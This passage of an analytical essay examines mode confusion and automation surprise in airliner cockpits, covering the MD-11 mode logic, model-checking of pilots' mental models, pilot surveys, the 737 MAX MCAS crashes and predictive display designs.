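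Andre and Degani divide the control of the car's speed into five conditions:

- The cruise control is off and the driver controls the speed.
- It is on, but the driver has not set a speed.
- It has a speed in memory, but the driver has disengaged it by braking.
- It is engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the accelerator.
- It is engaged and controls the speed itself.

Degani was overriding the cruise control but acted as though he had never set a speed. The switches look the same in both conditions. When the driver lifts his foot, the car keeps slowing if he has set no speed, but if he has been overriding the cruise control, it slows to 40 and then holds that speed.

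Let D(s) be what the system displays in state s. The cruise control has two states, s₁ and s₂, for which

D(s₁) = D(s₂) but P(F(s₁, e)) ≠ P(F(s₂, e))

where e is the car's speed falling to 40. A driver with only the display to go on cannot tell which behaviour will follow, even with a perfect knowledge of the rules. Andre and Degani call the human-machine system non-deterministic for this reason, although the cruise control itself responds in exactly the same way every time.

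The argument depends on the assumption that the driver doesn't remember what he did earlier. A driver who remembered setting the speed could have predicted the jolt. But the assumption is reasonable for designers to make, since a setting that does nothing for ten miles is easy to forget.

An airliner runs several modes at once, so its pilots have many more states to keep track of. Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008) say that a typical transport aircraft has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes.

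Riley wrote in Aviation Today in 2005 that 289 rules govern the transitions between vertical modes in the MD-11, a three-engined airliner, and that the pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them. He credited a study by researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado, but did not name it.

*Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) attributes the number to a 1996 Honeywell report by Lance Sherry and six colleagues. The 1998 paper describes the 289 rules as selecting targets and control modes in the software that flies the programmed vertical path. That is broader than Riley's wording, because a rule can select a new speed target without changing the mode.

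Riley's article is the source for the statement that training covered fewer than half of the rules. This fits the more general finding by Feary and colleagues that the cockpit did not directly display the logic that chose the targets, and that pilots received little or no training in how it behaved.

*A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of such rules. A typical vertical navigation function picks its altitude target from 16 possibilities and its speed target from 26, and pilots generally know only the few that come up most often. One of the rarer rules makes the aircraft level off immediately if, during a climb, the pilot selects an altitude below the aircraft. Another changes the mode when the aircraft exceeds its planned descent speed by a set margin, typically 20 knots. Cockpit displays generally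 do not show this threshold.

The MD-11's displays also grouped different behaviours together, much as the cruise control's switches did. Feary and colleagues describe two descents in which the mode annunciator showed the same labels, "PITCH" and "IDLE". In one, the aircraft has started down late and speeds up to within about 10 knots of its limit to get back to the planned path quickly. In the other, the planned path is too steep, so the aircraft holds its speed until the path flattens out. The pilot could tell which descent the aircraft was flying only from the displayed target speed.

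This software is deterministic, but a pilot has to predict its behaviour without knowing all of its rules or seeing all of its variables. Its predictability therefore depends on what the supervisor knows and can see, as well as on the software itself.

The remedy depends on which of these is lacking. Pilots can learn a missing rule through training, such as that turning a wheel can cancel a capture, but they could not learn it from an indicator light alone. A light would have reminded Degani that he had set the cruise control, which training would not have done.

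Some designs may have too many rules to learn. Rushby proposed measuring this by the size of the smallest mental model that would still track the system correctly. If even that model needs a great many states, people may be unable to operate the system reliably, however good the manual is. He also suggested testing a manual by writing it out as a state machine and comparing it with the real system. *Evaluating flight crew operator manual documentation* (Sherry and Feary, 1998) had made a similar comparison between the crew manual's description of one autopilot mode and the behaviour defined in the software.

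### What the method requires and what it leaves out

Model checking needs a finite written specification, so it cannot be applied to a system whose rules nobody knows. Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 states, far fewer than the tens of millions that similar programs routinely search. But quantities such as altitude can multiply the states beyond what a program can search, so the analyst has to replace them with simpler facts, such as whether the aircraft is close to its target. Joshi and colleagues found mode logic well suited to the method because it consists almost entirely of modes and yes-or-no conditions.

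The method also needs a model of what the pilot believes, which nobody can observe directly. Rushby argued that a plausible model is enough because the aim is to find faults, not to prove that there are none. If the autopilot's behaviour conflicts with a belief that a sensible pilot could easily hold, the designer has something to fix. Finding no mismatch is much weaker evidence, since it covers only pilots who hold that belief.

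Pilots also understand some parts of the automation much better than others. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% for one event to 86% for another. One way to get more realistic mental models would be to start from what training teaches and remove what pilots rarely use. Rushby took this idea from Denis Javaux and Peter Polson, who had suggested that people unconsciously simplify their models this way.

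A further assumption is that both machines receive the same events. In the incident at Atlanta, the captain unknowingly pushed a knob, so the autopilot received an input that his mental model did not. He could therefore have been wrong about the mode even if he had known every rule.

Such mistakes are common. Feary and colleagues cite a study of 184 reports of automation surprises that pilots sent to a US incident database between 1990 and 1994. Mistakes in entering the flight plan featured in 46% of the reports, insufficient knowledge of the automation in 18%, and failure to detect or anticipate a mode change in 20%. The categories overlap, but wrong beliefs about the rules were evidently only part of the problem. An analyst can add slips to the model, but only the ones they have thought of.

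Rushby did add one kind of forgetting, a rule called "whoops" that could at any moment flip the pilot's belief about whether the capture was armed. The program immediately found many mismatches. He then gave the autopilot a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and had the pilot consult it before every action. With the repaired design, the pilot's belief was correct after every action.

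That pilot always looks at the light, and nothing can change between looking and acting. The second condition matters because, with the original design, Palmer's captain could have checked a light just before reaching for the wheel and still acted on information that was a fraction of a second out of date.

The state machines do not represent time, so intervals of a tenth of a second and ten minutes are equivalent in the model. Rushby acknowledged that the method does not address excessive demands on a pilot's attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model. The second omission means the method misses much of what Sarter and Woods called inert knowledge, because a pilot who can recite the correct rule but fails to use it would pass the comparison.

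The program also does not indicate how likely or how dangerous a mismatch is. Its output shows an overshoot into another aircraft's altitude and an unwanted level-off as the same kind of error. Rushby deliberately left his model loose enough to allow sequences no aircraft could fly, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. This makes the search less likely to miss a real surprise, but someone who knows the aircraft then has to judge which results matter.

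## How often pilots are surprised, why, and the 737 MAX accidents, 2009 to 2024

Rushby's program could find possible surprises but could not estimate how often pilots would meet them on ordinary flights. The best figures come from a questionnaire that 200 Dutch airline pilots filled in. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, estimated from the answers that a pilot has about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the surprises they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude or speed.

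*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) gives more detail from the same survey. The pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours and made a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is very roughly one in every 110 flights. Only one of the surprises damaged an aircraft.

Extrapolating from what pilots remembered, De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a reportable surprise once every one to three years, while De Boer and Dekker estimate about once every three years. The lower rate is consistent with pilots having three surprises a year, 10% of them serious enough to report. At one reportable surprise a year, a third of all surprises would be reportable, including many that never put the aircraft into an undesired state.

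The questionnaire asked pilots about their most recent surprise, described as a moment when they had wondered aloud what the automation was doing or how it had got into a mode. Many answers probably concerned minor puzzles. One pilot explained that if you program a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft may turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot knew why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

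De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and during duty periods of over eight hours. They concluded that surprises come from the complexity of the system and its interface rather than from errors in pilots' thinking.

### Complacency or sensemaking

De Boer and Dekker tested that conclusion by comparing two explanations of why surprises happen.

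Complacency and automation bias explain surprises mainly in terms of attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews earlier studies of both problems. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones draw their attention away from the automated one. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. People then miss problems the aid hasn't flagged, or follow its advice when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

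In their combined model, an operator who sees the automation work well for a long time monitors it less and less carefully. Even one visible failure may then reduce the operator's trust considerably. On this account, pilots are surprised because they trust the automation too much and do not watch it closely enough.

In their sensemaking explanation, published in 2016, Rankin, Woltjer and Field attribute surprise to how pilots interpret what they see. Pilots interpret it through a frame, their current idea of what is going on, which also guides what they look for next. They may overlook signs that do not fit the frame until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. Then they are surprised and have to find a frame that fits better. This can happen even to a pilot who watches the displays diligently, because the displays are ambiguous or the pilot does not know how the automation behaves in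 that situation.

The explanations suggest different remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey wanted to make people more resistant to complacency and bias, while Rankin and colleagues wanted pilots to practise with ambiguous and conflicting information.

De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions and compared them with the pilots' answers about their most recent surprise.

| Question | Complacency and bias | Sensemaking | Pilots' answers |
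|---|---|---|---|
| Did you lose trust in the system? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change, 9% a loss in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alert or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alert, 5% the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor situation awareness | Poor knowledge of the system | 63% system malfunction, 24% wrong input, 19% lack of knowledge, 12% too much trust, 8% poor situation awareness |

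They concluded that the sensemaking explanation fitted better on all three points, but the answers support that conclusion less firmly than the table suggests.

Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 41% reported losing at least some trust in the automation. Under the complacency model, a failure may reduce trust a lot but does not have to, and a pilot who realises that he typed the wrong altitude has no reason to trust the automation less. The survey also did not establish whether the pilots' trust was reasonable before the surprise. A pilot who trusted the automation too much, and still did afterwards, would also have answered "no change".

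The 89% is even weaker evidence, because pilots cannot report a surprise that nobody noticed. The questionnaire also asked pilots for an occasion when they had exclaimed something, which favours surprises they noticed themselves. It asked who noticed the surprise but not how long that took, so a complacent pilot who noticed after five minutes would count the same as a careful one who noticed after five seconds.

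De Boer and Dekker report that the answers to both questions were statistically significant, but their tests only compared the answers with an even spread across the options. If most pilots had lost a great deal of trust, the result would also have been significant. The tests therefore rule out random answering but do not favour either explanation.

### What the pilots blamed

The percentages for causes do not all seem to have the same denominator. Pilots could choose several causes, and they gave 315 reasons for 180 surprises. They mentioned too much trust 38 times (12% of the reasons, 21% of the surprises) and poor situation awareness 25 times (8% and 14%). But the 63% for system malfunction must be a share of the surprises, since 63% of the reasons would be 198 mentions, more than there were surprises.

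De Boer and Dekker do not give counts for wrong input and lack of knowledge. If their percentages are shares of the surprises, about 43 pilots mentioned wrong input and about 34 mentioned lack of knowledge. Too much trust, with 38, would have been a slightly more common answer than lack of knowledge. If the percentages are shares of the reasons, the five causes in the table account for about 312 of the 315 reasons. That would leave about three for the four other causes on the list and the space for "other", which is possible but unlikely.

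Another question avoids this problem. Pilots rated how often each factor contributes to automation surprises in general, from 1 (never) to 6 (very often). Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and too much trust averaged 2.9, which slightly favours the sensemaking explanation.

Most of the support for it therefore depends on the pilots who blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker took this answer as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system. They noted that a pilot may say "malfunction" when the automation is broken, when it works as built but is poorly designed, or when it does what its designers intended but the pilot expected something else. They thought the pilot's mistaken expectation was the most likely explanation because aircraft systems have to meet strict certification standards.

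Pilots do sometimes report faults that did not exist, as when the MD-88 captain said that the altitude capture "didn't arm." But a broken system is much more likely to surprise a pilot than a working one, so malfunctions should be much more common among surprises than they are in general. De Boer and Dekker also accepted what pilots said about their own trust but rejected what they said about the cause, though pilots could be poor judges of both.

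De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports are unreliable and that relying on volunteers may have biased their estimate of how common surprises are. They designed the survey mainly to measure that rate, and afterwards chose the questions for comparing the explanations. Dekker had already taken a position in the debate, since the paper cites his earlier work for the view that using terms such as complacency blames the operator without explaining anything.

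Both explanations can apply to the same event. A gap in a pilot's knowledge creates the wrong expectation, and too much trust can delay the pilot's check of it. The survey is good evidence that pilots do not see complacency as the main cause of everyday surprises, but people are not well placed to report their own complacency.

### Incident reports and the FAA's review

Incident reports make up for some of these weaknesses, because outside analysts can work out what happened from the pilot's account. For *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched the reports that airline crews sent to a confidential US database in 2012 and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the pilots. More than half occurred during arrival and approach, and 13% in cruise.

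Pilots were the first to notice in 78% of the cases, a little below the figure in the Dutch survey. But air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20%, whereas no pilot in the Dutch survey credited a controller. When the aircraft went off course, controllers noticed first in 63% of the cases. Those pilots had a wrong expectation and apparently didn't know it was wrong until the controller spoke. The controllers' share is probably inflated, because pilots have more reason to file a report when a controller has caught them off course. Even so, the reports are good evidence that the Dutch survey missed an important kind of surprise.

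Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. They attributed 66% of these to pilots' errors in operating the automation and 24% to the automation or another technical system. In the Dutch study, pilots blamed malfunctions for 63% of surprises, so the contrast gives some support to De Boer and Dekker's rereading. But some of the operating errors may have been slips of the finger rather than misunderstandings of the system. Trippe and Mauro also warn that the reports seldom contained enough information to confirm a malfunction.

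Pilots made 52% of the errors while trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control and 20% while dealing with an equipment problem. Only 28% had no outside trigger. Trippe and Mauro therefore wanted changes to arrival and approach procedures as well as better training and displays.

In 110 of the 200 reported cases, pilots used automation to recover, and in the other 90 they flew by hand. Pilots often kept using the automation after a surprise, which is some evidence that they still trusted it, although they may have kept it on because they were busy.

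The fullest source on more serious events is *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which a working group prepared for the FAA. The group's members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines and research, and included Sarter and Woods. They reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world whose final reports were available by July 2009, and 734 US incident reports from 2001 to 2007.

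| What the group found in the reports | Accidents | Major incidents | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots understood the automation inadequately | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Displays gave no trend or other help in predicting what would happen | 27% | 30% | 4% |

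The group chose events that involved flight path management systems, so these percentages are not shares of all accidents. There were only 26 accidents, so 27% is seven of them.

The large difference between the columns on understanding may come more from who wrote the reports than from the events. Accident investigators look into what a crew knew, but a pilot describing his own mistake may not realise that he misunderstood the automation, or may not say so. The overconfidence figures are also a reason not to dismiss complacency, at least in accidents. The Dutch survey provides little evidence about accidents because nearly all the surprises it covered ended harmlessly.

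The working group also had data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. The way pilots used modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings that observers gave for use of automation in the busier phases of flight. Many airlines had told crews to call out each mode change and check it against the display, but crews who did this correctly could still become confused about the mode. The crews who avoided confusion anticipated what a mode would do. They used more knowledge and discussed the plan more thoroughly beforehand than the procedures required.

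This is some of the best field evidence that projection matters separately from perception. But it is observational, so crews who anticipated well may have been better pilots in other ways. Several airlines told the group that they had stressed mode awareness so much that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, a program that pilots could not easily identify kept pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

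Boeing had added the program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX feel and handle like the previous generation of 737s. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. They can turn a wheel connected to the stabiliser by cables, or use thumb switches that control an electric motor. The flight control computer can also run the motor for the autopilot, MCAS or a system called speed trim.

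A pilot could not have predicted what pulling back on the column would do, according to Barshi and colleagues, who drew on the official investigations. If the autopilot or speed trim drives the nose down by mistake, pulling back operates a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the trim motor. But MCAS is meant to work while the pilot is pulling back, so the designers disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back would therefore stop the autopilot or speed trim but not MCAS, and the pilot might not know which was running.

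Problems on the Lion Air flight began before MCAS activated. A sensor on the left side was giving a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking. Within seconds, alerts showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings did not match.

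The 737 has separate instruments and computers for each side, and when they disagree, the crew has to decide which side is right. The checklist for unreliable airspeed could have helped the crew do this. The captain asked for it, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they ever completed it. Barshi and colleagues think that fear and the constant shaking reduced the pilots' ability to reason, which is plausible but hard to establish from a voice recording.

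The crew then retracted the flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. This was normal after takeoff, but it also armed MCAS, a program nobody on board knew existed. MCAS relied on the faulty left sensor, which showed the nose too high, so it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.

The captain asked for the flaps to go partly down again and trimmed the nose back up. MCAS does not operate with the flaps down, so the crew could have landed safely that way. But the flaps came up again, and the transcript does not explain why. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used his thumb switch, which stopped MCAS and undid its effect. The sensor was still wrong, so MCAS kept starting again. According to Barshi and colleagues, MCAS had activated 21 times in a row when the captain handed control to the first officer. The aircraft was correctly trimmed then, but the first officer did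 not use the thumb switch enough to counter the activations that followed, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The pilots could not fully answer the supervisor's questions during this sequence. They could only half answer "What is it doing?" because they could feel the nose becoming heavy, but the cockpit did not identify the system running the trim. To answer "Why is it doing that?", they would have needed to know about MCAS and realise that it was acting on a false sensor reading. They were very unlikely to guess the answer to "How did we get here?" because retracting the flaps had no obvious connection with the trim. They could not answer "What will it do next?" because they did not know that pulling back would fail, or that MCAS would start again after each correction.

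The captain controlled the aircraft without these answers. He repeatedly countered MCAS but never mentioned it aloud, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware that he was countering it. He could redirect the system without understanding it, whereas the crew stuck in approach mode knew which mode they were in but could not get out of it. Because he had not put the problem into words, he could not pass it on to his colleague.

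According to Barshi and colleagues, the Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had received refresher training in the procedure for disabling it, yet they too were unable to understand what was happening to their aircraft. Telling pilots that the system existed was evidently not enough, at least when they had to recognise it among several alarms soon after takeoff.

Complacency explains little about the Lion Air accident, because a warning of an imminent stall had alarmed the crew before MCAS first acted. Sensemaking fits the accident much better, because the pilots had conflicting information and nobody had given them the explanation they needed.

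### "Wrong, strong and silent"

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024), an article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, places such cases in a broader category of misbehaving automation that has a great deal of autonomy and authority. MCAS was wrong because it acted on a false angle-of-attack reading, strong because it could keep moving the stabiliser however hard the pilots pulled back, and silent in that it gave no indication of its own activity. The shaking column and the alerts were symptoms of the faulty sensor, and none of them pointed to MCAS.

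In seminar slides, Woods (2025) connects the same idea with a 1950 warning about literal-minded machines by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (not Earl Wiener, who surveyed the 757 pilots). Woods describes a literal-minded system as one that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the actual world. MCAS correctly followed its rule for an aircraft whose nose was too high, but the nose of the aircraft it was controlling was not too high.

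An engineer could reply that this was an ordinary design fault. Boeing had let a program move a powerful control surface repeatedly based on data from one sensor. Engineers have long known how to avoid that by making the program compare two sensors and limiting how much it can do. Boeing's revised software, which the FAA approved in 2020, did both.

For these two accidents, the reply is largely right. If MCAS had compared the sensors, it would not have activated, and the pilots would not have needed to understand it. The Lion Air crew would still have had a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings, but MCAS would not have repeatedly pushed the nose down.

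The reply is weaker as a general policy because it depends on finding the fault in time. Barshi and colleagues argue that designers could have found the floor switch problem with the kind of comparison Rushby made for the MD-88, but they did their analysis after the accidents, when they already knew where to look. Airlines and manufacturers interviewed by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group worried that failures with no checklist might be becoming more common, partly because aircraft systems had become too interconnected for anyone to test every combination. When such a failure occurs, the crew has to work out what the automation is doing, and a display that names the active system would help even if the designers had not foreseen the fault.

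Barshi also asks supervisors to maintain "proper paranoia", the expectation that even a very reliable machine may do something unexpected at any minute. That might help against complacency, but it would have done little for the Lion Air pilots, who knew from takeoff that something was wrong and needed to know what.

Woods also concludes that more capable machines will do more damage when they misbehave. The MAX accidents are not good evidence for this, because MCAS was a simple program with a narrow task. It was dangerous because it controlled the stabiliser.

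## Cockpit displays that show what the autopilot will do next, 1996 to 2021

The flight mode annunciator shows pilots the name of a mode, usually abbreviated. To predict what the aircraft will do, a pilot has to notice the name, remember how that mode behaves, and apply that knowledge to the aircraft's current height, speed and route.

Pilots often miss mode changes, even though a green box temporarily highlights each new label. Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) found that 30 to 40% of the changes go undetected. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The annunciator showed every change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

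It is also hard to remember what the mode names mean, because several modes apply at once. In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins counted 7 roll modes, 9 pitch modes and 5 autothrottle modes on the Boeing 747-400. That allows 315 combinations, of which about 60 occur.

Hutchins also rode in the cockpit on airline flights. One departure from San Diego requires aircraft to stay at or below 8,000 feet early on, to keep clear of military jets. Three of the five Boeing 757 crews he watched were surprised when their aircraft levelled off there. Air traffic control had cleared one of these crews to climb straight to 14,000 feet. They set 14,000 on the panel of knobs and engaged vertical navigation, but the aircraft began to level off at the old limit, which was still in the programmed route. To foresee this, the crew had to remember a line of text on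 a keyboard page as well as know that vertical navigation was on.

### Icons and plain names

When pilots chose a mode, Hutchins wanted them to see what it would do. His interface, completed in 1996, replaced the panel of knobs with a graphical display where pilots touched an icon to select a mode.

In one of Hutchins's cases, a captain pressed the button for following the programmed route when the next waypoint was almost level with the wingtip. The aircraft turned sharply towards it, and when the captain tried again later, it made another unexpected turn. The button looks the same wherever the waypoint is. To prevent such surprises, Hutchins proposed that pilots engage this mode by touching the waypoint on the map, since they would then have to find it first. A prototype went into a NASA simulator, and Hutchins based the test flights on the incidents he had collected.

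Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000) describes an annunciator redesigned to use pictures. During a descent, it showed an aeroplane with its nose down, the speed it was holding and the altitude where it would level off. The pilot no longer had to combine the label for the active mode with the label for the armed mode.

Feary and colleagues' experimental annunciator for the MD-11 still used words, but they named the aircraft's behaviour instead of the control modes that produced it. Without any change to the 289 underlying rules, it labelled the two descents "LATE DESCENT" and "DESCENT OVERSPEED", where the old display had shown "PITCH" and "IDLE" for both. A pilot who saw "LATE DESCENT" could expect the aircraft to speed up and would know that it might miss an altitude limit.

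Their experiment made a comparison that the earlier cockpit studies lacked. They randomly assigned 27 MD-11 pilots to three groups. The first flew with the ordinary display and had no extra training. The second took a laptop course of up to two hours on vertical navigation, then flew with the ordinary display. The third took the same course and flew with the new display. During a flight from Portland to Seattle, the researchers stopped the simulator eight times and asked the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next.

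| Share of correct answers | New display and course | Course only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the aircraft is doing now | 83% | 70% | 60% |
| What the annunciator will show next | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| The next altitude target | 96% | 79% | 64% |
| All quiz questions about the next situation | 83% | 77% | 79% |

The new display's advantage on the annunciator question is partly an artefact, because pilots who had it needed to choose one behaviour name, while the others had to work out two control modes. Feary and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the question sheets used the new display's vocabulary.

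The bottom row is a better test of prediction because everyone answered the same questions, and there the group with the new display scored only four points higher than the untrained group. One of these figures may be a misprint, since the accompanying text describes both trained groups as better at predicting than the untrained one. The pilots who used the new display also had the least experience on the MD-11, an average of 604 hours against 1,672 for the untrained group, so the comparison may understate the display's benefit. The experiment is reasonable evidence that behaviour names help pilots understand what the autopilot is doing, but weaker evidence that they help pilots predict what it will do next, except for the altitude target. No group had the new display without the course, so its effect on untrained pilots is unknown.

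### Drawing the path ahead

Computerised cockpits had a map of the horizontal route from the start, but no equivalent picture of climbs and descents. *Development and Evaluation of an Electronic Vertical Situation Display* describes one that Vakil, Midkiff and Hansman worked on at MIT in 1996. Boeing designed an optional version for the 737 in 2003. It shows the planned path from the side, with a line extending from the aircraft at its current angle of climb or descent.

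That line is a good forecast only if nothing changes. NASA researchers therefore developed a system that uses the autopilot's settings and rules, the aircraft's performance and the wind to calculate the path the aircraft will fly over the next five minutes. The display shows this path as a green line beside the magenta line of the plan, and marks each point where the mode will change with a green circle and the new mode's name.

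*Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, describes a descent towards New York's Kennedy airport. The aircraft must cross the CAMRN waypoint at 11,000 feet and 250 knots. The flight management system plans to descend at about 290 knots with the engines at idle, then flatten the path shortly before CAMRN to lose speed. But as the descent begins, air traffic control asks the crew to slow to 250 knots immediately.

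A jet has trouble slowing down while descending steeply, so the aircraft descends less steeply now and ends up above the planned path. After it slows to 250 knots, it can descend more steeply again. The planned path flattens before CAMRN so that the aircraft can slow down there, but the aircraft will already have lost that speed and can keep descending, so the two paths meet at the waypoint.

| What the pilot wants to know | Existing displays | With the forecast added |
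|---|---|---|
| Which mode is active? | An abbreviated name | The same name |
| Is the aircraft on the plan? | No, it is well above the magenta line | The same |
| Will it cross CAMRN at 11,000 feet? | Apparently not, because the line at the present angle passes too high | Yes, because the green line meets the magenta line there |
| When will the mode change? | Not shown | At the green circle |

A label such as "VNAV SPD" shows how the autopilot is controlling the aircraft but not where the aircraft will be in three minutes. The existing side view makes pilots more likely to misjudge that future position.

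Etherington and colleagues tested the system with 20 pilots, in ten crews, from three airlines. Without the forecast, every pilot extended the speed brakes, panels that add drag, to force the aircraft back to the planned path. The forecast let pilots see that this was unnecessary, and leaving the brakes retracted saved 500 pounds of fuel. Pilots rated the system's acceptability just above 6 out of 7.

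The result is limited evidence about surprises because, before the test, the researchers had shown the pilots a video of the same arrival with the same instruction to slow down, and had then demonstrated it in a practice flight. The published findings on the forecast are mostly ratings and comments, and none of the failures in the test flights was designed to test it. Many pilots also forgot about the forecast when they became busy and went back to using the brakes.

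### Boeing's redesign and the interpreter display

Randall Mumaw, a psychologist, worked on mode confusion at Boeing. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), which he presented in London, described a programme meant to produce recommendations for training and for the design of the automation and its interface. He and his Boeing colleague Daniel Boorman later designed a new autoflight interface from scratch.

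According to Rosenkrans, their design meant pilots no longer had to memorise rules for each mode. Its labels described the flight path, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", and it showed a preview line for targets the pilot entered by hand. It also made clear whether the aircraft was following those targets or the programmed route, which the crew leaving San Diego had needed to know. It had seven modes for everything from taxiing to landing, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner.

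Boeing tested prototypes, but the design did not become standard in airliner cockpits. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) wrote that a handful of redesigns had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. He had helped create one of the best-known alternatives, so his verdict is not neutral, though the MD-11 results partly support it.

His "plan B" was to keep the existing interface and add an "interpreter" display beside it, which would show in simple graphics what the autoflight system was doing and what it would do next. Pilots would still have the old mode names but would no longer have to work out the system's behaviour from them.

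Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations*, tested a display called "Automation Does What?" in a NASA simulator. They compared it with a cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787, using pilots' comments and guided discussion. Mumaw was a co-author, and in his 2021 paper he thanks several of the same people for helping to build and evaluate the interpreter, so the display and the interpreter are probably the same design or closely related. He described the evaluation as initial work.

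### Fewer modes or better training

Some airlines had already found a cruder way to deal with too many modes. Hutchins reports that Southwest put metal covers over the buttons for vertical and lateral navigation on its 737s. This prevented surprises from those modes, but the airline also lost functions it had paid for. United kept vertical navigation but did not teach it at its training centre because it considered the function too complex. It expected pilots to learn it on passenger flights, where they would also discover its surprises.

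Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers could simplify the automation much, because it has to handle a complex and changing environment. The technical paper *Developing a Pilot-Centered Autoflight Interface* (2000) offers a way around this objection by separating functional complexity from conceptual complexity. It recommends building the interface on what pilots already know, so that a system could do just as much while giving them fewer new ideas to learn. The journalist Guy Norris describes a Honeywell prototype along these lines, in which pilots entered air traffic control's instructions almost as they received them. Demonstrations suggested that pilots could learn the basics in about ten minutes instead of weeks. That figure comes from the manufacturer, and learning the basics is much easier than predicting rare events.

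Training is the remedy that airlines can adopt without changing the aircraft. In the MD-11 experiment, pilots who received only the course had higher scores on most measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement.

Mauro and colleagues analysed 178 usable questionnaires from pilots who had tried to explain unexpected events. The captains averaged more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,000, but neither rank nor hours predicted who explained the events well. Where the pilots had learned about automation did not predict it either.

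Pilots who thought the flight management system more predictable gave better explanations. In the hardest event, a missed altitude limit during a programmed descent, the pilots who explained it better considered the system both more predictable and more complex. Understanding the system's rules probably makes it seem predictable, so persuading pilots that it is predictable would not necessarily help.

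Consistently good explanations of that descent came from 21% of the pilots, compared with 83% for an aircraft that overshot the radio beam to the runway. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those appear to be numbers of pilots printed as percentages.) A pilot flying by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reasons as the autopilot, whereas the missed limit depended on calculations that the pilot could not see.

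Mauro and colleagues therefore want training to cover, for each mode, what the automation controls, which data it uses, which targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. This would give pilots rules they could apply in new situations that memorised procedures don't cover.

As with Degani's cruise control, though, rules are not enough when the display omits something they depend on. In another of the events, a pilot selects a new heading just after takeoff, but the aircraft keeps going straight because the autopilot does not accept turns until the aircraft reaches a certain height. Most aircraft do not display that height.

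### Why airliners changed little

Mumaw attributes the lack of change to economics, specifically common type ratings, certification risk and training costs. A type rating qualifies a pilot to fly a particular type of aircraft. If a new model shares its rating with an older one, an airline can move pilots between them without a full new course, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to keep the cockpit familiar. The regulator might also reject a new interface or approve it late. Even if the new interface were better, airlines would have to retrain pilots who have spent years on the old one.

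These reasons explain why a design can do well in a simulator and still not reach an airliner. They also explain the appeal of the interpreter display, which an airline could add to its existing aircraft, though the confusing modes would remain and pilots would have one more screen to watch.

The side view of the vertical path has had more success and is now an option on the Boeing 737, 777 and 787 and the Airbus A350. But Etherington and colleagues point out that it does not show upcoming mode changes, even when the system has that information. They hope that fuel savings will persuade airlines to pay for the full forecast. In 2021, Mumaw found that the interfaces on the newest airliners had changed little.

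### What the forecast depends on

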